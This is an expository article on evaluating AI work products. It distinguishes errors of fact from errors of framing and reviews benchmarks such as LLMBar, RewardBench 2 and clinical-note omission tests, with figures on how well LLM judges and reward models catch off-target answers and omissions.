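# Errors of framing versus errors of fact in evaluating AI work products

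## How an error of framing differs from an error of fact

Companies, researchers and programmers now get finished work from AI systems, such as document summaries, reports and changes to programs. Somebody has to judge each piece before relying on it. The best-known fault is a false statement, but work can also fail when everything in it is true. A report can correctly answer a question that nobody asked, and a summary can get every detail right but leave out the fact that the reader's decision depended on.

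An error of fact is a statement in the output that is false or that its stated source does not support. An error of framing occurs when every statement in the output is true, but the output does not do what the request, or the purpose behind it, called for. A checker can find an error of fact by comparing the output line by line with its source or other evidence, without knowing who wanted the output or why. To find an error of framing, the checker also needs the request, and often the reason for it.

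The effect shows up in measurements of automatic fact-checkers. The well-known FActScore splits an answer into small claims, looks each one up, and gives the share that the evidence supports. In *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o answer several thousand questions and then make two damaged copies of each answer, one with the key information deleted and one with it falsified. For a question about which tribe Geronimo led, the copy with the deletion still explains that he was not a hereditary chief, but it doesn't name a tribe. On questions with a single right answer, FActScore gave the intact answers 82.6%, the falsified ones 76.6% and the ones with the key information deleted 82.8%. A different score, which starts from a list of points that a good answer to the question should contain, fell from 27.7% to 19.1%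 after the deletion. FActScore takes its claims from the answer itself, so it has nothing to look up when a claim is missing.

Some developers deliberately separate the two kinds of error. *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (2025), a paper on models that score answers, includes a prompt that gives the checker both the question and the answer but limits it to factual errors, excluding structure, logic and missing content.

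### Four kinds of framing error

- Answering an adjacent question, one close in topic and wording to the question asked. A tenant asks whether the landlord may raise the rent before the lease ends, and gets a correct account of the notice a landlord must give for a rise afterwards.
- Optimising the wrong axis, that is, a quality other than the one the requester needed. A clinic asks for a more reliable backup program and gets one that runs in half the time.
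- Omitting the decisive point, the fact, provision or judgment on which the right answer turns. A summary of a drug trial gives the fall in blood pressure and leaves out that the investigators stopped the trial over liver damage.
- Listing considerations without committing to an answer. A couple asks which of two mortgages to take and gets eleven accurate remarks about fixed and variable rates.

The following invented case includes both kinds of error. A company that ships glassware buys all its packaging from one supplier, Halden, under a contract that expires in March. A manager gives an AI system the contract, two years of delivery records and access to the web, and asks whether to renew. The system returns a six-page report on the packaging market that covers its size, the price of cardboard over five years, the market shares of Halden and four competitors, and the likely effect of new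 recycling rules.

A fact-checker looks up all sixty statements in the report and finds them correct. If one had been wrong, say a market share of 41% where the true figure was 14%, the fact-checker would have caught it and somebody would have corrected it, but the correction would not have helped the manager decide. The report omits Halden's late deliveries, which stopped the packing line twice last autumn, and clause 9 of the contract, under which renewal fixes a price 12% higher for three years. Both facts were in the files. The six pages might make a decent market survey, but the manager had not asked for one. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide to testing AI systems that act over many steps, makes the general point that research quality can only be judged against the task, since a market scan and due diligence for an acquisition call for different things.

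A response to the same request could go wrong in other ways. A careful comparison of Halden with its rivals on price alone would use the wrong criterion, since the manager's problem is late delivery. A contract summary that skips clause 9 would omit a decisive point. A page of sound reasons for and against, with no recommendation, would leave the manager to do the job the request was meant to hand over.

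### Where the border blurs

Omissions are the largest group of doubtful cases. Every summary leaves things out, so an omission is an error of framing only when it leaves out a decisive point. To judge whether it does, a checker needs the source as well as the request, because nobody could learn of clause 9 from the manager's question and the six pages alone.

Emphasis can also make an error hard to classify. If Halden delivered every December order on time but was late in the other eleven months, a reader who sees only the December figure will come away believing something false. This is an error of framing if we judge the statement itself, but it looks more like an error of fact if we judge the belief it produces. Judging the statement is probably the better rule, if only because a checker can apply it without guessing what readers will infer.

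Short answers are also awkward to classify because part of their meaning comes from the question. *Beyond Facts* (Hao, Yu and You, 2025) uses the term "intent hallucination" for answers that omit or misread part of a request, whether or not they are accurate. In one example, a model must list Spanish explorers who sailed around the world. It names Ferdinand Magellan, adding that he came from Portugal and sailed under the Spanish flag. The paper classes this answer as factually accurate but failing to meet the request. But including Magellan in the list amounts to claiming that he was a Spanish explorer who sailed around the world, which is false on both counts, since he was Portuguese and died in the Philippines before the voyage ended.

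*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) builds a test from answers like this. Each question asks which technical standard applied on a given date, so the same answer is right for a date before a newer standard replaced the old one and wrong for a date after. A checker needs the request to notice the mistake. But if one writes the wrong answer out as a full sentence that includes the question's conditions, the sentence is false, and that seems a fair test for an error of fact. The Halden report has no error of fact by this test, because its sentences stay true however one completes them.

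Some requests do not reveal their purpose. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "Is coffee good for you?" An answer about antioxidants and alertness may suit most people but be unacceptable to somebody with high blood pressure. Of the 3,580 requests the study sampled from five common test collections, GPT-4o labelled 76% as open-ended and 18% as missing information essential to any answer. When evaluators received an invented background for the person asking, agreement rose by roughly 3 to 10 percentage points among language models and by 3 to 5 among people, and in some comparisons the ranking of two models reversed. Evaluators therefore assume a purpose when a request does not reveal one, and part of their disagreement over whether an answer has missed the point comes from assuming different purposes.

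### The error of the third kind and the XY problem

Statisticians were writing about this mistake by the 1950s. Their textbooks distinguish an error of the first kind, rejecting a true hypothesis, from an error of the second kind, failing to reject a false one. Kimball (1957), in *Errors of the Third Kind in Statistical Consulting*, added the error of "giving the right answer to the wrong problem". In one of Kimball's cases, an engineer wanted to estimate the average and spread of particle sizes with an instrument that missed the smallest particles. A busy statistician gave the engineer a paper on samples truncated in this way. The paper was sound, but the engineer's figures were not a sample of particle sizes. They were the percentages of particles larger than each of a series of preset sizes, which call for a different analysis. The mistake was noticed only because one of the engineer's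 results fell outside a table in the paper.

Kimball attributed such errors to poor communication between statistician and client, and noted that people usually get a right answer to the question they ask, but that the question often has little bearing on their real problem. Kimball also saw that errors of the third kind are hard to count, because they become known only when somebody corrects them.

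The term "error of the third kind" never had one generally accepted meaning. Frederick Mosteller used it in 1948 for rejecting a false hypothesis for the wrong reason, and Henry Kaiser used it in 1960 for getting the direction of an effect wrong. Systems theorists adopted Kimball's sense, which was solving the wrong problem. *Dialectical Decision Theory* (Mitroff and Betz, 1972) proposed structured conflict over values as a way to avoid this error in decision-making. *On systemic problem solving and the error of the third kind* (Mitroff and Featheringham, 1974) defined the error as the probability of solving a problem other than the one that needed solving, and tried to derive it from how the value of a problem state changes with the description of the problem. Two decades later, *Deconstructing Statistical Questions* (Hand, 1994) still argued that many statisticians pursue mathematically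 convenient questions instead of the ones researchers need answered.

Technical support has its own version, the XY problem, in which someone asks how to make a chosen method work without mentioning the goal. Dominus (1998) described the pattern in a newsgroup for the programming language Perl and wished it had a name. The everyday example was a programmer who asks how to check whether an array, a plain list, contains a certain string. Usually the best reply is to use a hash, a structure that makes such lookups easy. Dominus liked to guess at the real goal, but found guessing difficult and personally risky, because an asker who wanted a literal answer may take the reply for a joke. Raymond and Moen, in *How To Ask Questions The Smart Way*, instead advise askers to describe the goal rather than the step.

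The XY problem goes wrong earlier than the Halden report, where the manager asked a good question and the output did not match it. In Dominus's newsgroup, an answer can match the question perfectly and still fail, because the question itself leads away from what the person wants.

### Graders and their error rates

Graders of AI outputs include human raters, LLM judges and reward models. Anthropic treats expert human judgment as the gold standard, though it is slow and expensive. Researchers often report how far two raters agree as kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance. An LLM judge is a language model prompted to score or compare outputs, sometimes against a written list of criteria called a rubric. A reward model has learned from recorded preferences to give an output a numerical score, which developers often use to train other models.

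An automated test is code that checks a condition its author set beforehand. It takes little effort to run and repeat, but it covers only what the author thought of. A test could confirm that the Halden report names the supplier and cites five sources. The test itself can also miss the task's purpose. Anthropic describes a flight-booking exercise that its model Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" by finding a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result.

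Graders also differ in how many outputs they see at once. In single-output grading, which *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) defines under another name, the grader gives one output an absolute score. In pairwise comparison, the grader picks the better of two outputs for the same request. Reward models typically learn from pairs and then score outputs singly. Whether a pairwise comparison exposes a framing error depends largely on the other output. Pairing the Halden report with half a page that advises against renewal because of the late deliveries makes the error easy to see. But if both outputs are market reports, the better one wins and the manager still has no answer. Pairwise judgments were also less stable in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025), where adding superficial features that LLM judges favour reversed about 35% of pairwise preferences,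 against 9% when the judge gave absolute scores.

A grader's detection rate is the share of flawed outputs it flags, and its false alarm rate is the share of sound outputs it flags. A detection rate means little alone, because a grader that flags everything would catch every flawed output. Shah and colleagues guarded against this by pairing each wrong citation with the same citation at a date when it was correct. In their pilot, one model flagged almost every old citation whatever the date, so its high detection rate did not come from checking dates. They also counted an error as caught only when the judge gave the right reason for the flag. The same precaution makes sense for framing, since a judge might mark the Halden report down for its length rather than its framing.

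Even moderate false alarm rates matter when most outputs are sound. Suppose that 10 reports in 100 contain a framing error, and that a judge catches 8 of those and wrongly flags 18 of the other 90. Its detection rate is 80% and its false alarm rate 20%, but fewer than a third of its 26 flags are right, and it passes 74 reports when 90 deserved to pass. In general, if θ is the true share of sound outputs, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, the judge passes a share

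θ(1 − f) + (1 − θ)(1 − d).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating a judge's error rates from a set of outputs that people have also labelled, because the uncorrected pass rate is generally biased. The correction treats the human labels as correct, so if the people overlook framing errors, a judge that overlooks the same ones will be counted as right about them.

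### Harder or easier to catch?

Expectations differ on whether graders will find errors of framing harder to catch than errors of fact. Hao and colleagues expect that they will, because a search can expose a false claim, whereas an answer that meets most of a complicated request gives little sign of the part it missed. They fact-checked answers that had broken at least one of the request's conditions. The share that passed ranged from 14% to 98% across models and topics, and from 30% to 64% for GPT-4o. The models date from 2024, and the Magellan case suggests that the fact check was lenient, but a checker looking only for false statements would have accepted many of these answers.

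Framing errors are plausibly easier to catch than factual errors when the request alone reveals them, as when the output answers an adjacent question or omits a recommendation. Verifying sixty statements about the packaging market takes sources and perhaps an afternoon, while a grader can notice that none of them answers the question about renewal by rereading it. Rereading the question is much less likely to be enough for clause 9, which a grader can find only by going back to the contract. It fails for the XY problem, because it leads the grader to repeat the asker's mistake.

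Hao and colleagues report a result that bears on the rereading. They asked an LLM judge to rate, from 1 to 10, how far each answer addressed its request, and the mean squared error against human scores was 4.72. When a model first broke the request into separate conditions and checked each one, the error fell to 0.50. The gap probably overstates the benefit, because the human raters had used a similar list of conditions, which favours the second method. To test the two expectations fairly, researchers would plant both kinds of error in comparable outputs and give them to the same graders. If framing errors are harder to detect, graders will catch fewer of them than of the false statements at the same false alarm rate.

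## Spotting an answer to an adjacent question

An answer to an adjacent question shares most of its vocabulary with a correct answer, and automatic graders have had trouble with such answers for decades. After a 1999 competition between question-answering systems, Breck, Burger and colleagues compared human assessors' verdicts with those of Qaviar, a program that marked a response correct if it contained enough of the words in an answer key. Their paper, *How to Evaluate Your Question Answering System Every Day*, reports that Qaviar agreed with the assessors 93% to 95% of the time. In a random sample of 990 responses, Qaviar and the assessors disagreed on 72, and 27 of those were relevant to the question but did not specifically answer it. One question asked who had fired Maria Ybarra from a council position in San Diego, and the answer was Bruce Henderson. The disputed response gave part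 of the reason for the firing and mentioned "Jim Sills, Henderson's top assistant", so it contained half of the key without identifying who fired her.

LLM judges do more than match words, so a test for them needs off-target answers that are fluent and close to the topic. It also needs to pair each one with a clearly better, on-target answer to the same request. Test designers usually create the off-target answer by deliberately answering a slightly different request.

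### How LLMBar builds its Neighbor pairs

Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, used this method in LLMBar, a collection of 419 requests, each with one output that follows the request and one that does not. The researchers took 100 "natural" pairs from existing data on people's preferences, removing or repairing pairs where the choice was a matter of taste. They designed the other 319 pairs, called adversarial, to mislead a judge. In 134 of these, the Neighbor set, the worse output answers an adjacent request.

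To make a Neighbor pair, the researchers start from a request I in a collection D and look for another request that is near it but not too near. A separate model turns each request into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that requests with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two requests, written sim, is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way. The adjacent request I′ is then

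I′ = arg max sim(I, I″), over all I″ in D with sim(I, I″) < ε.

The search returns the request most similar to I among those whose similarity to I is below a threshold ε. Without the threshold, it would tend to return a paraphrase of I, and a good answer to a paraphrase is also a good answer to I.

A weak model, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, then answers the real request. The off-target answer is the one already in the collection for I′. A person or a stronger model such as ChatGPT wrote it, so it tends to be the better written of the two.

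The researchers then had four ChatGPT-based judges compare the two answers in each pair, in both orders. To keep only pairs that fool judges, they discarded any pair for which most of the eight verdicts were right. They checked the remaining pairs by hand, because an answer to the adjacent request sometimes satisfies the real one too.

One request was to calculate the surface area of a cube with side length 4, and a similar one asked how to calculate the surface area of a cube. The weak model answered the first with 144, which the researchers corrected to 96. Without that correction, the judge would have had to weigh an error of fact against an error of framing. The off-target answer, which responds to the second request, gives the formula 6s². It is longer and more informative than "96", but it leaves the calculation to the user. It isn't purely an error of framing, since it also describes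 the area as the side multiplied "by itself twice", which sounds more like the volume.

### What the 2023 scores measured

With a plain prompt that asked only which output was better, GPT-4 chose correctly in 93.5% of the natural pairs and 64.2% of the Neighbor pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Zeng and colleagues raised the Neighbor score to 78.7% by adding general rules to the prompt. The main rule was to consider whether the output carries out the instruction precisely before considering qualities such as accuracy and detail. The score rose to 85.4% when GPT-4 also wrote up to three questions that a good output for the particular request should satisfy, and its own answer to use as a reference. When GPT-4 was given only the rules and asked to reason in writing before its verdict, the score fell from 78.7% to 75.0%, and in its reasoning it often favoured the more polished output even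 more strongly.

The rules gave the judge no new information about the request, yet they removed about 40% of its errors. GPT-4 had either detected the mismatch and still scored the better writing higher, or did not check for a mismatch at all. Either way, the errors came more from what the judge gave weight to than from an inability to understand the request.

The filter makes these scores lower than the same judge would get on ordinary off-target answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the ChatGPT judges get 900 of 1,000 pairs right. The filter removes those 900. If GPT-4 would have erred on 40 of the original pairs, and 36 of them are among the hard 100 that remain, its accuracy falls from 96% to 64% without any change in the judge.

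ChatGPT scored 17.9% on the Neighbor pairs with the plain prompt, far below chance, but its role in filtering the pairs guaranteed a low score. LLaMA-2-70B, which had no part in the filtering, scored only 19.0%, and two reward models scored 17.9% and 38.1%. The filter evidently selected pairs that misled models of that period in general, probably because those models all favoured polished answers.

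Careful readers had much less trouble. Two of the researchers who had not helped to curate the pairs judged a sample of 80 from the whole benchmark and agreed with each other on 94%, including 57 of the 60 adversarial pairs. They were told to choose the output that better followed the request, so GPT-4 with the rules is a fairer comparison than GPT-4 with the plain prompt. The 94% measures agreement across all the types of pair, not accuracy on Neighbor pairs alone.

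### RewardBench 2 and the judges of 2026

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) adapted the method to test reward models and LLM judges, but without the filter. For the Focus set, a language model slightly changed 495 requests from real chatbot conversations, and answers to the changed requests became the wrong options. Each original request has one on-target answer and three off-target ones, so random guessing picks the right answer 25% of the time. The Factuality set has the same four-way format, but its wrong options contain factual errors. Some errors occurred naturally, and others came from models told to make subtle mistakes.

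The top reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 98.4% on Focus and 84.6% on Factuality. All 21 leading models in the results scored higher on Focus than on Factuality, by 3.5 to 29 points.

The researchers did not match the two sets in difficulty, so the results don't establish that graders notice an answer to the wrong question more readily than a false statement. Many of the factual errors were deliberately subtle, while how far the off-target answers strayed depended on the rewritten request. The researchers verified the rewriting method by hand instead of checking every example. However, two language models labelled the Factuality answers as accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers kept only answers on which both agreed. This probably made the factual errors easier to catch by removing many of those that language models find hardest to see.

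Later scores are mixed. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, had newer models rate each answer separately from 1 to 10, with extended reasoning switched off, and counted a tie for first place as an error. Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rubrics*, gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash all four answers at once, using the part of the benchmark they did not set aside for developing their own method.

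| Judge | How it graded | Focus | Factuality |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | separately, one rating | 70.1% | 76.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | separately, average of eight ratings | 81.8% | 86.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | separately, one rating | 72.1% | 71.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | separately, average of eight ratings | 83.2% | 84.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | all four together | 88.6% | 69.1% |

The advantage on Focus is large for the judge that compared the answers directly, and small or reversed for the judges that rated them one at a time. This fits the idea that off-target answers are easy to recognise next to an on-target one, while comparing four answers helps less in deciding which is false. But the judges are also different models, so the table is only suggestive.

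Many of the failures with single ratings were ties. Across all categories, GPT-5.4 gave the top mark to more than one answer in 20.4% of examples, and averaging eight ratings reduced this to 4.5%. The judge often rated the on-target answer slightly higher on average, but the difference was too small to show up in a single whole-number rating.

Lail and Markham also added a sentence to the prompt telling the judge to consider whether the response directly addresses the query. GPT-5.4's Focus score with one rating rose from 70.1% to 72.3%, which is within the margin of error. The rules in LLMBar had raised GPT-4's score by 14.5 points. Newer judges may already give priority to the request, or the sentence may matter less because nobody deliberately made the off-target answers in Focus better written. Writing its own criteria had also helped GPT-4, but when DeepSeek-V4-Flash did this for each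 request, its Focus score fell from 88.6% to 87.4%.

Model size seems to matter more for judging Factuality than Focus. GPT-5.4 nano, the smallest version in Lail and Markham's study, scored 51.0% on Focus and 45.6% on Factuality with single ratings. The full model scored 19 points higher on Focus and 31 points higher on Factuality. A plausible reason is that checking a fact without looking it up takes knowledge that small models lack, while a judge can assess focus by comparing the answer with the request.

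### Scoring relevance by regenerating the question

Developers can also score relevance without showing a judge any alternative answer. RAGAS, a set of automatic measures for systems that look up documents before answering, includes a metric called answer relevancy. A language model reads the answer and writes several questions that it could be answering. The metric then compares their embeddings with the embedding of the question that the user really asked. *RESIN* (2026), a paper on a document-retrieval system, gives the formula as

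AR = (1/N) Σ cos(E(gᵢ), E(q)),

where q is the user's question, g₁ to g_N are the generated questions (three in this case), and E turns a question into its embedding. The score does not depend on truth, and a false answer can score well if it addresses the question directly.

The metric should work when an answer is far off target. Given the market report in the Halden case, a model would generate questions such as "How large is the packaging market?", which are not very similar to "Should we renew the contract?" But when an answer addresses a closely related question, the generated questions will resemble that adjacent question, so the answer will score roughly sim(I, I′). LLMBar's selection formula makes this similarity as large as it can below the threshold, so the Neighbor procedure in effect searches for the off-target answers that this metric is least able to mark down.

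On the cube request, the metric might even score the wrong answer higher. The formula would lead a model to generate "How do you calculate the surface area of a cube?", which is nearly what the user asked. The model could generate almost any question from "96".

*Evaluation of RAG Metrics for Question Answering in the Telecom Domain* (2024) reports that some of the generated questions were incorrect or mere paraphrases. Many embeddings also give high similarity scores even to random sentences, so no particular score separates relevant answers from irrelevant ones.

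*ragR* (2026), which describes a software package for such evaluations, reports a closer match with human ratings. In three experiments with 30 questions each, the metric's average error was between 0.05 and 0.125 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the human raters judged every answer fully relevant in two of the experiments and gave an average of 0.96 in the third, so there were hardly any off-target answers for the metric to detect.

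### When the question rests on a false premise

Sometimes answering the question as asked is the error. One collection of test questions includes "Which year did Anne Frank give birth to Johann Wolfgang von Goethe?" A bare "1749" is an error of fact, because it means that Anne Frank gave birth to Goethe in that year. Some other replies that accept a false premise are errors of framing. Suppose the manager had asked how to cancel the automatic renewal of the Halden contract, which actually expires in March without renewing. A correct general account of cancelling automatic renewals would contain no false statement, but the manager would waste a morning on it. Answer relevancy would probably be high for both replies and lower for one that corrected the premise, because the questions generated from a correction would differ from the one asked.

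An LLM judge can check a reply quite well once somebody has identified the premise. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026), the judge received the presupposed claim with each response and decided whether the response agreed with it, disagreed or was neutral. The judge's F1 score, which accounts for both misses and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect judge, was 0.93 on 397 examples labelled by three people. Its F1 was lowest on neutral responses, at 0.80.

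Finding the false premise is harder, and systems that look for one tend to challenge true premises too. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, compared several methods on four sets of questions, each containing both true and false premises. Models that simply answered the questions rarely challenged a premise, so they did best on true premises and badly on false ones. Models that first had to decide whether a question contained a false assumption caught many more, but they also "corrected" people who had made no mistake. This trade-off appeared in almost every setting.

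Which approach is better overall depends on how common false premises are. The researchers read 100 questions from real chatbot conversations and found a false premise in about 13. They then weighted the average scores accordingly:

V = 0.13 V_F + 0.87 V_T,

where V_F is the score on questions with a false premise and V_T the score on the others, both on a scale from 1 to 5. With these weights, a method has to gain almost seven points on false premises for every point it loses on true ones. Plain answering had the best weighted score, and the method that began by looking for false assumptions had the worst on all four collections.

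Wang and colleagues traced the problem to fact-checking. They had Gemini 3 Flash check individual premises from questions about cancer, with access to web search. It rejected 96% of the false premises but accepted only 31% of the true ones. On simpler premises about people and places, it rejected 93.7% of the false ones and accepted 76.3% of the true ones. Even at those rates, a system checking 100 premises, 13 of them false, would catch 12 of the false ones and wrongly reject about 21 true ones. Reasoning before the verdict usually made the model less likely to accept a premise. When it had no sources, reasoning first lowered its acceptance of true premises about cancer from 33% to 22%.

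The weighted score overstates the case for plain answering. With a sample of 100, the true share could be anywhere from about 8% to 21%, and it may be higher in medicine or law, where the people asking know less. The formula also penalizes a needless correction as heavily as an uncorrected false belief, which is hard to accept when the belief concerns cancer treatment. Still, an LLM judge required to check the premises of every request would probably raise many false alarms for the same reason.

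### Judging an answer with nothing beside it

In LLMBar and the Focus set, every group of answers includes one that is on target. Recent judges usually rank it above close off-target alternatives, at least when the answers are much shorter than a full report. The results don't show how a judge would handle an off-target answer alone, or a group of four off-target answers. Someone who has commissioned a single report normally has no other answer to compare it with.

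Rating each answer separately does not show whether a judge can spot an answer to an adjacent question if the benchmark checks only which answer scored higher. A judge that gave the Halden market report 8 out of 10 and half a page on the late deliveries 9 would be correct on both benchmarks. If the half page did not exist, the market report would still pass with its 8.

An experiment in LLMBar gives some idea of how often this might happen. GPT-4 rated each output from 0 to 9 without seeing the other. With the plain prompt and ties counted as half right, its accuracy on Neighbor pairs was 63.8%, almost the same as in direct comparison, but it gave different scores in only 67.9% of the pairs. These percentages imply that it scored the on-target answer higher in 64 of the 134 pairs, lower in 27 and the same in 43. In just over half of the pairs, the off-target answer scored at least as high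 as the on-target one. The pairs were filtered and the model is old, so the proportion would very likely be smaller today.

With the rules, the self-written criteria and the reference answer, GPT-4 gave equal scores in only 9% of pairs, and its accuracy rose to 85.1%. The judge's own answer presumably partly substitutes for the missing on-target one. This fails if the judge misreads the request, because its reference will then answer the same adjacent question.

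A direct test would give the judge one answer at a time and ask whether the answer addresses the request. It would report both the detection rate for off-target answers and the false alarm rate for on-target ones. Researchers could run it with the answers already in LLMBar and RewardBench 2.

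## Spotting what an accurate summary leaves out

A grader can catch an answer to a slightly different question by rereading the request, but that seldom reveals an omission. Suppose a summary of a hospital stay says that the patient takes 50 mg of a drug when the chart says 5 mg. The grader can catch the error by looking up the dose in the chart. If an otherwise accurate summary leaves out the patient's penicillin allergy, checking each sentence won't reveal the problem. The grader has to start from the chart, notice the allergy, decide that the summary should mention it, and read the whole summary to confirm that it doesn't.

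### Finding missing lines

In 2025 language models had trouble spotting omissions even when they could compare the text with a complete original. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models a document and a copy missing about a tenth of its lines, and asked them to list the missing lines. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers and code changes from GitHub. The task requires no judgment about importance, and an ordinary file-comparison program could do it. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an average F1 score of 71.2%. No model scored above 40% on the code changes.

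The researchers also tested three of the models on finding added lines, taken from a Harry Potter collection. The models scored nearly 99.5% on the poems and at least 86.2% on the code changes. Their scores on missing lines averaged about 57 points lower. Part of this gap probably comes from the choice of material, since a line about Harry Potter stands out in a poem or a piece of code even without the original for comparison.

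Fu and colleagues suspect the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on other relevant words as it processes each one. A deleted line leaves nothing to draw on. When they put a marker at each gap, scores rose by 35.7% on average. This fits their explanation, though a marker would help any reader by showing where to look. Models also tended to do worse when fewer lines were missing, which is discouraging because a summary may omit only one important fact.

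Those models are well out of date, and newer ones may be much better at comparing two copies. But a summary is harder to check than a copy, because it rewords its source and should omit most of it.

Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, had already tested LLM judges on ordinary answers. They used GPT-4 Turbo to damage good answers in 22 ways, including removing a critical fact (69 answers) and turning a fact into its opposite (91 answers). Even with the best prompts, the judges missed the damage in more than half of the cases on average. That average also covers spelling mistakes, wrong formulas and other errors, so it is weak evidence about omissions. One prompt told the judge to look for fabricated content in factual answers, which gave it no reason to mark down a deletion.

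### Clinical notes with one known flaw

The most detailed evidence comes from medicine, where AI "scribes" listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. In three published audits of such notes, omissions made up 54% to 86% of errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tests whether LLM judges can catch such omissions. The researchers work at Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI systems, and they designed one of the methods they recommend. They released their test data, prompts and almost all of the judges' verdicts.

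To test for omissions, the researchers first needed notes that omitted nothing important. They checked 98 notes that clinicians had written for two public collections of acted or simulated consultations. Every note differed materially from its transcript, in 7 to 11 places on average, so the researchers built their own answer key. Without seeing any note, a model listed the facts in each transcript with a supporting quotation for each, and three further model checks audited the list. Tested on consultations whose facts people had already written down, this method recovered 646 of the 650. The researchers then corrected the clinicians' notes against the lists to produce a clean set.

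The researchers made flawed copies, or twins, of each clean note, with a single change in each copy. Some lacked one fact, and others had one false statement added or one detail altered. Removing a fact was difficult because about 32% of the facts in the clinical notes appeared in more than one place. A panel of models accepted only 71 of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact, so the researchers also made partial removals, which deliberately left some trace of it.

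The final test had 293 pairs with an omission, 202 pairs with added or altered content, and 112 clean notes. In 150 of the omissions, the fact was completely missing from the note. In 86, part of it remained, and in 57 it still appeared in full elsewhere in the note.

### Results for eight judge designs

Fox and colleagues built eight judges by combining three two-way choices. They told the judge either to check only that the transcript supported the note or to check for missing information as well. They asked for either a yes-or-no verdict or a score from 0 to 10, and they either asked once or asked eight times and combined the answers. All eight judges used the same GPT-family model with extended reasoning switched off.

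Their main measure, called paired discrimination, is how often a judge gives the flawed note a lower score than its clean twin, with a tie counting as half:

D = P(s_flawed < s_clean) + ½ P(s_flawed = s_clean).

A judge that cannot tell the two notes apart scores 0.5. The eight designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content and 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. Four of them had no instruction to look for omissions, so their low scores are unsurprising. The four with that instruction still scored only 0.54 to 0.63.

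Most of the omission pairs were built in a later round than the pairs with false content, and this difference might have made the false content easier to spot. But the best of the eight designs still scored 0.83 on a separate collection of medical texts in which physicians had labelled wrong statements.

These figures overstate how well the judges would do in practice, where a note arrives without a complete version for comparison. On single notes, the best of the eight judges flagged 8.3% of those with an omission and 6.5% of the complete ones, a difference small enough to be noise. One of the yes-or-no designs flagged 42.3% and 32.1%, but few hospitals would want that many false alarms.

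The choice of model matters too. A Gemini model with one of the same prompts still scored lower on omissions (0.68) than on false content (0.96). On single notes, it flagged 19.9% of those with an omission and 2.1% of the clean ones. The researchers could not switch off its reasoning entirely, so the improvement may come from the reasoning, the model or both.

### Remedies that did little

Composo's production judge had an instruction that omissions "are NOT errors", and it flagged 16.4% of the notes with an omission. Deleting that instruction did not help, and the share fell to 13.1%. Adding an explicit instruction to report clinically significant omissions raised it to 25.6%. All three versions flagged 12.1% of the clean notes, so the new instruction improved detection without adding false alarms, but the judge still failed to flag about three quarters of the notes with an omission.

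Asking the judge eight times instead of once raised paired discrimination by 0.036 on average, and asking for a score instead of a verdict raised it by 0.053. The researchers also tried GEPA, a program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt after examining the mistakes it produces. GEPA's best prompt for the whole-note judge gained 0.004 on notes not used in training, far less than the normal variation between runs.

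Extended reasoning helped more, raising one plain judge from 0.57 to 0.67 on omissions, but it barely helped a judge with a longer, hand-written prompt. It also improved detection of false content, so a gap remained between that and detection of omissions.

Fox and colleagues explain these failures much as Fu and colleagues explained theirs. The open question "Is anything missing?" gives the judge nothing specific to check. If they are right, a judge should do better when someone first breaks the question into narrower ones.

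### Checking fact by fact

Their repair follows the steps they had used to build the test:

1. A model lists the clinically important facts in the transcript without seeing the note.
2. Another model removes weak or duplicate facts and grades the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral.
3. A judge decides, for each fact, whether the note contains it.
4. The system flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

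A simpler version without the second step scored 0.79 on omissions in a held-out set of pairs, while the best whole-note judge scored between 0.53 and 0.65 over three runs. To find out why, the researchers gave a whole-note judge a list of facts but still asked it for one overall score. Its score rose from 0.57 to 0.63, about a third of the way to the fact-by-fact method's score, so most of the improvement seems to come from asking about each fact separately.

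The method can still fail at the last step if the system averages its answers. A typical list has about 38 facts, so one missing fact lowers the share covered by less than 3 percentage points. Coverage averaged 95.3% for clean notes and 92.9% for notes with an omission. With the threshold set to flag 2.1% of clean notes, averaging caught 7.6% of the notes with an omission. The rule about critical facts caught 20.6% using the same answers and with the same false alarm rate.

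In an early run, GEPA's winning prompt similarly had the judge list the transcript's facts and then look for each one in the note. The prompt did poorly at first because the judge had no room to reason. With extended reasoning, the judge caught more omissions than the fact-by-fact system at about a tenth of the cost per note ($0.046 versus $0.45). However, it flags an omission only by giving a score below 10, whereas the fact-by-fact system identifies the missing fact.

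| Method | Paired, false content | Paired, omissions | Flags notes with an omission | Flags clean notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole note, support only, yes or no, asked once | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Whole note, support and completeness, yes or no, asked eight times | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Whole note, support and completeness, scored eight times | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |
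| Fact by fact, flag if a critical fact is absent | 0.661 | 0.795 | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| One prompt that lists facts first, with reasoning | 0.978 | 0.670 | 36.9% | 6.2% |

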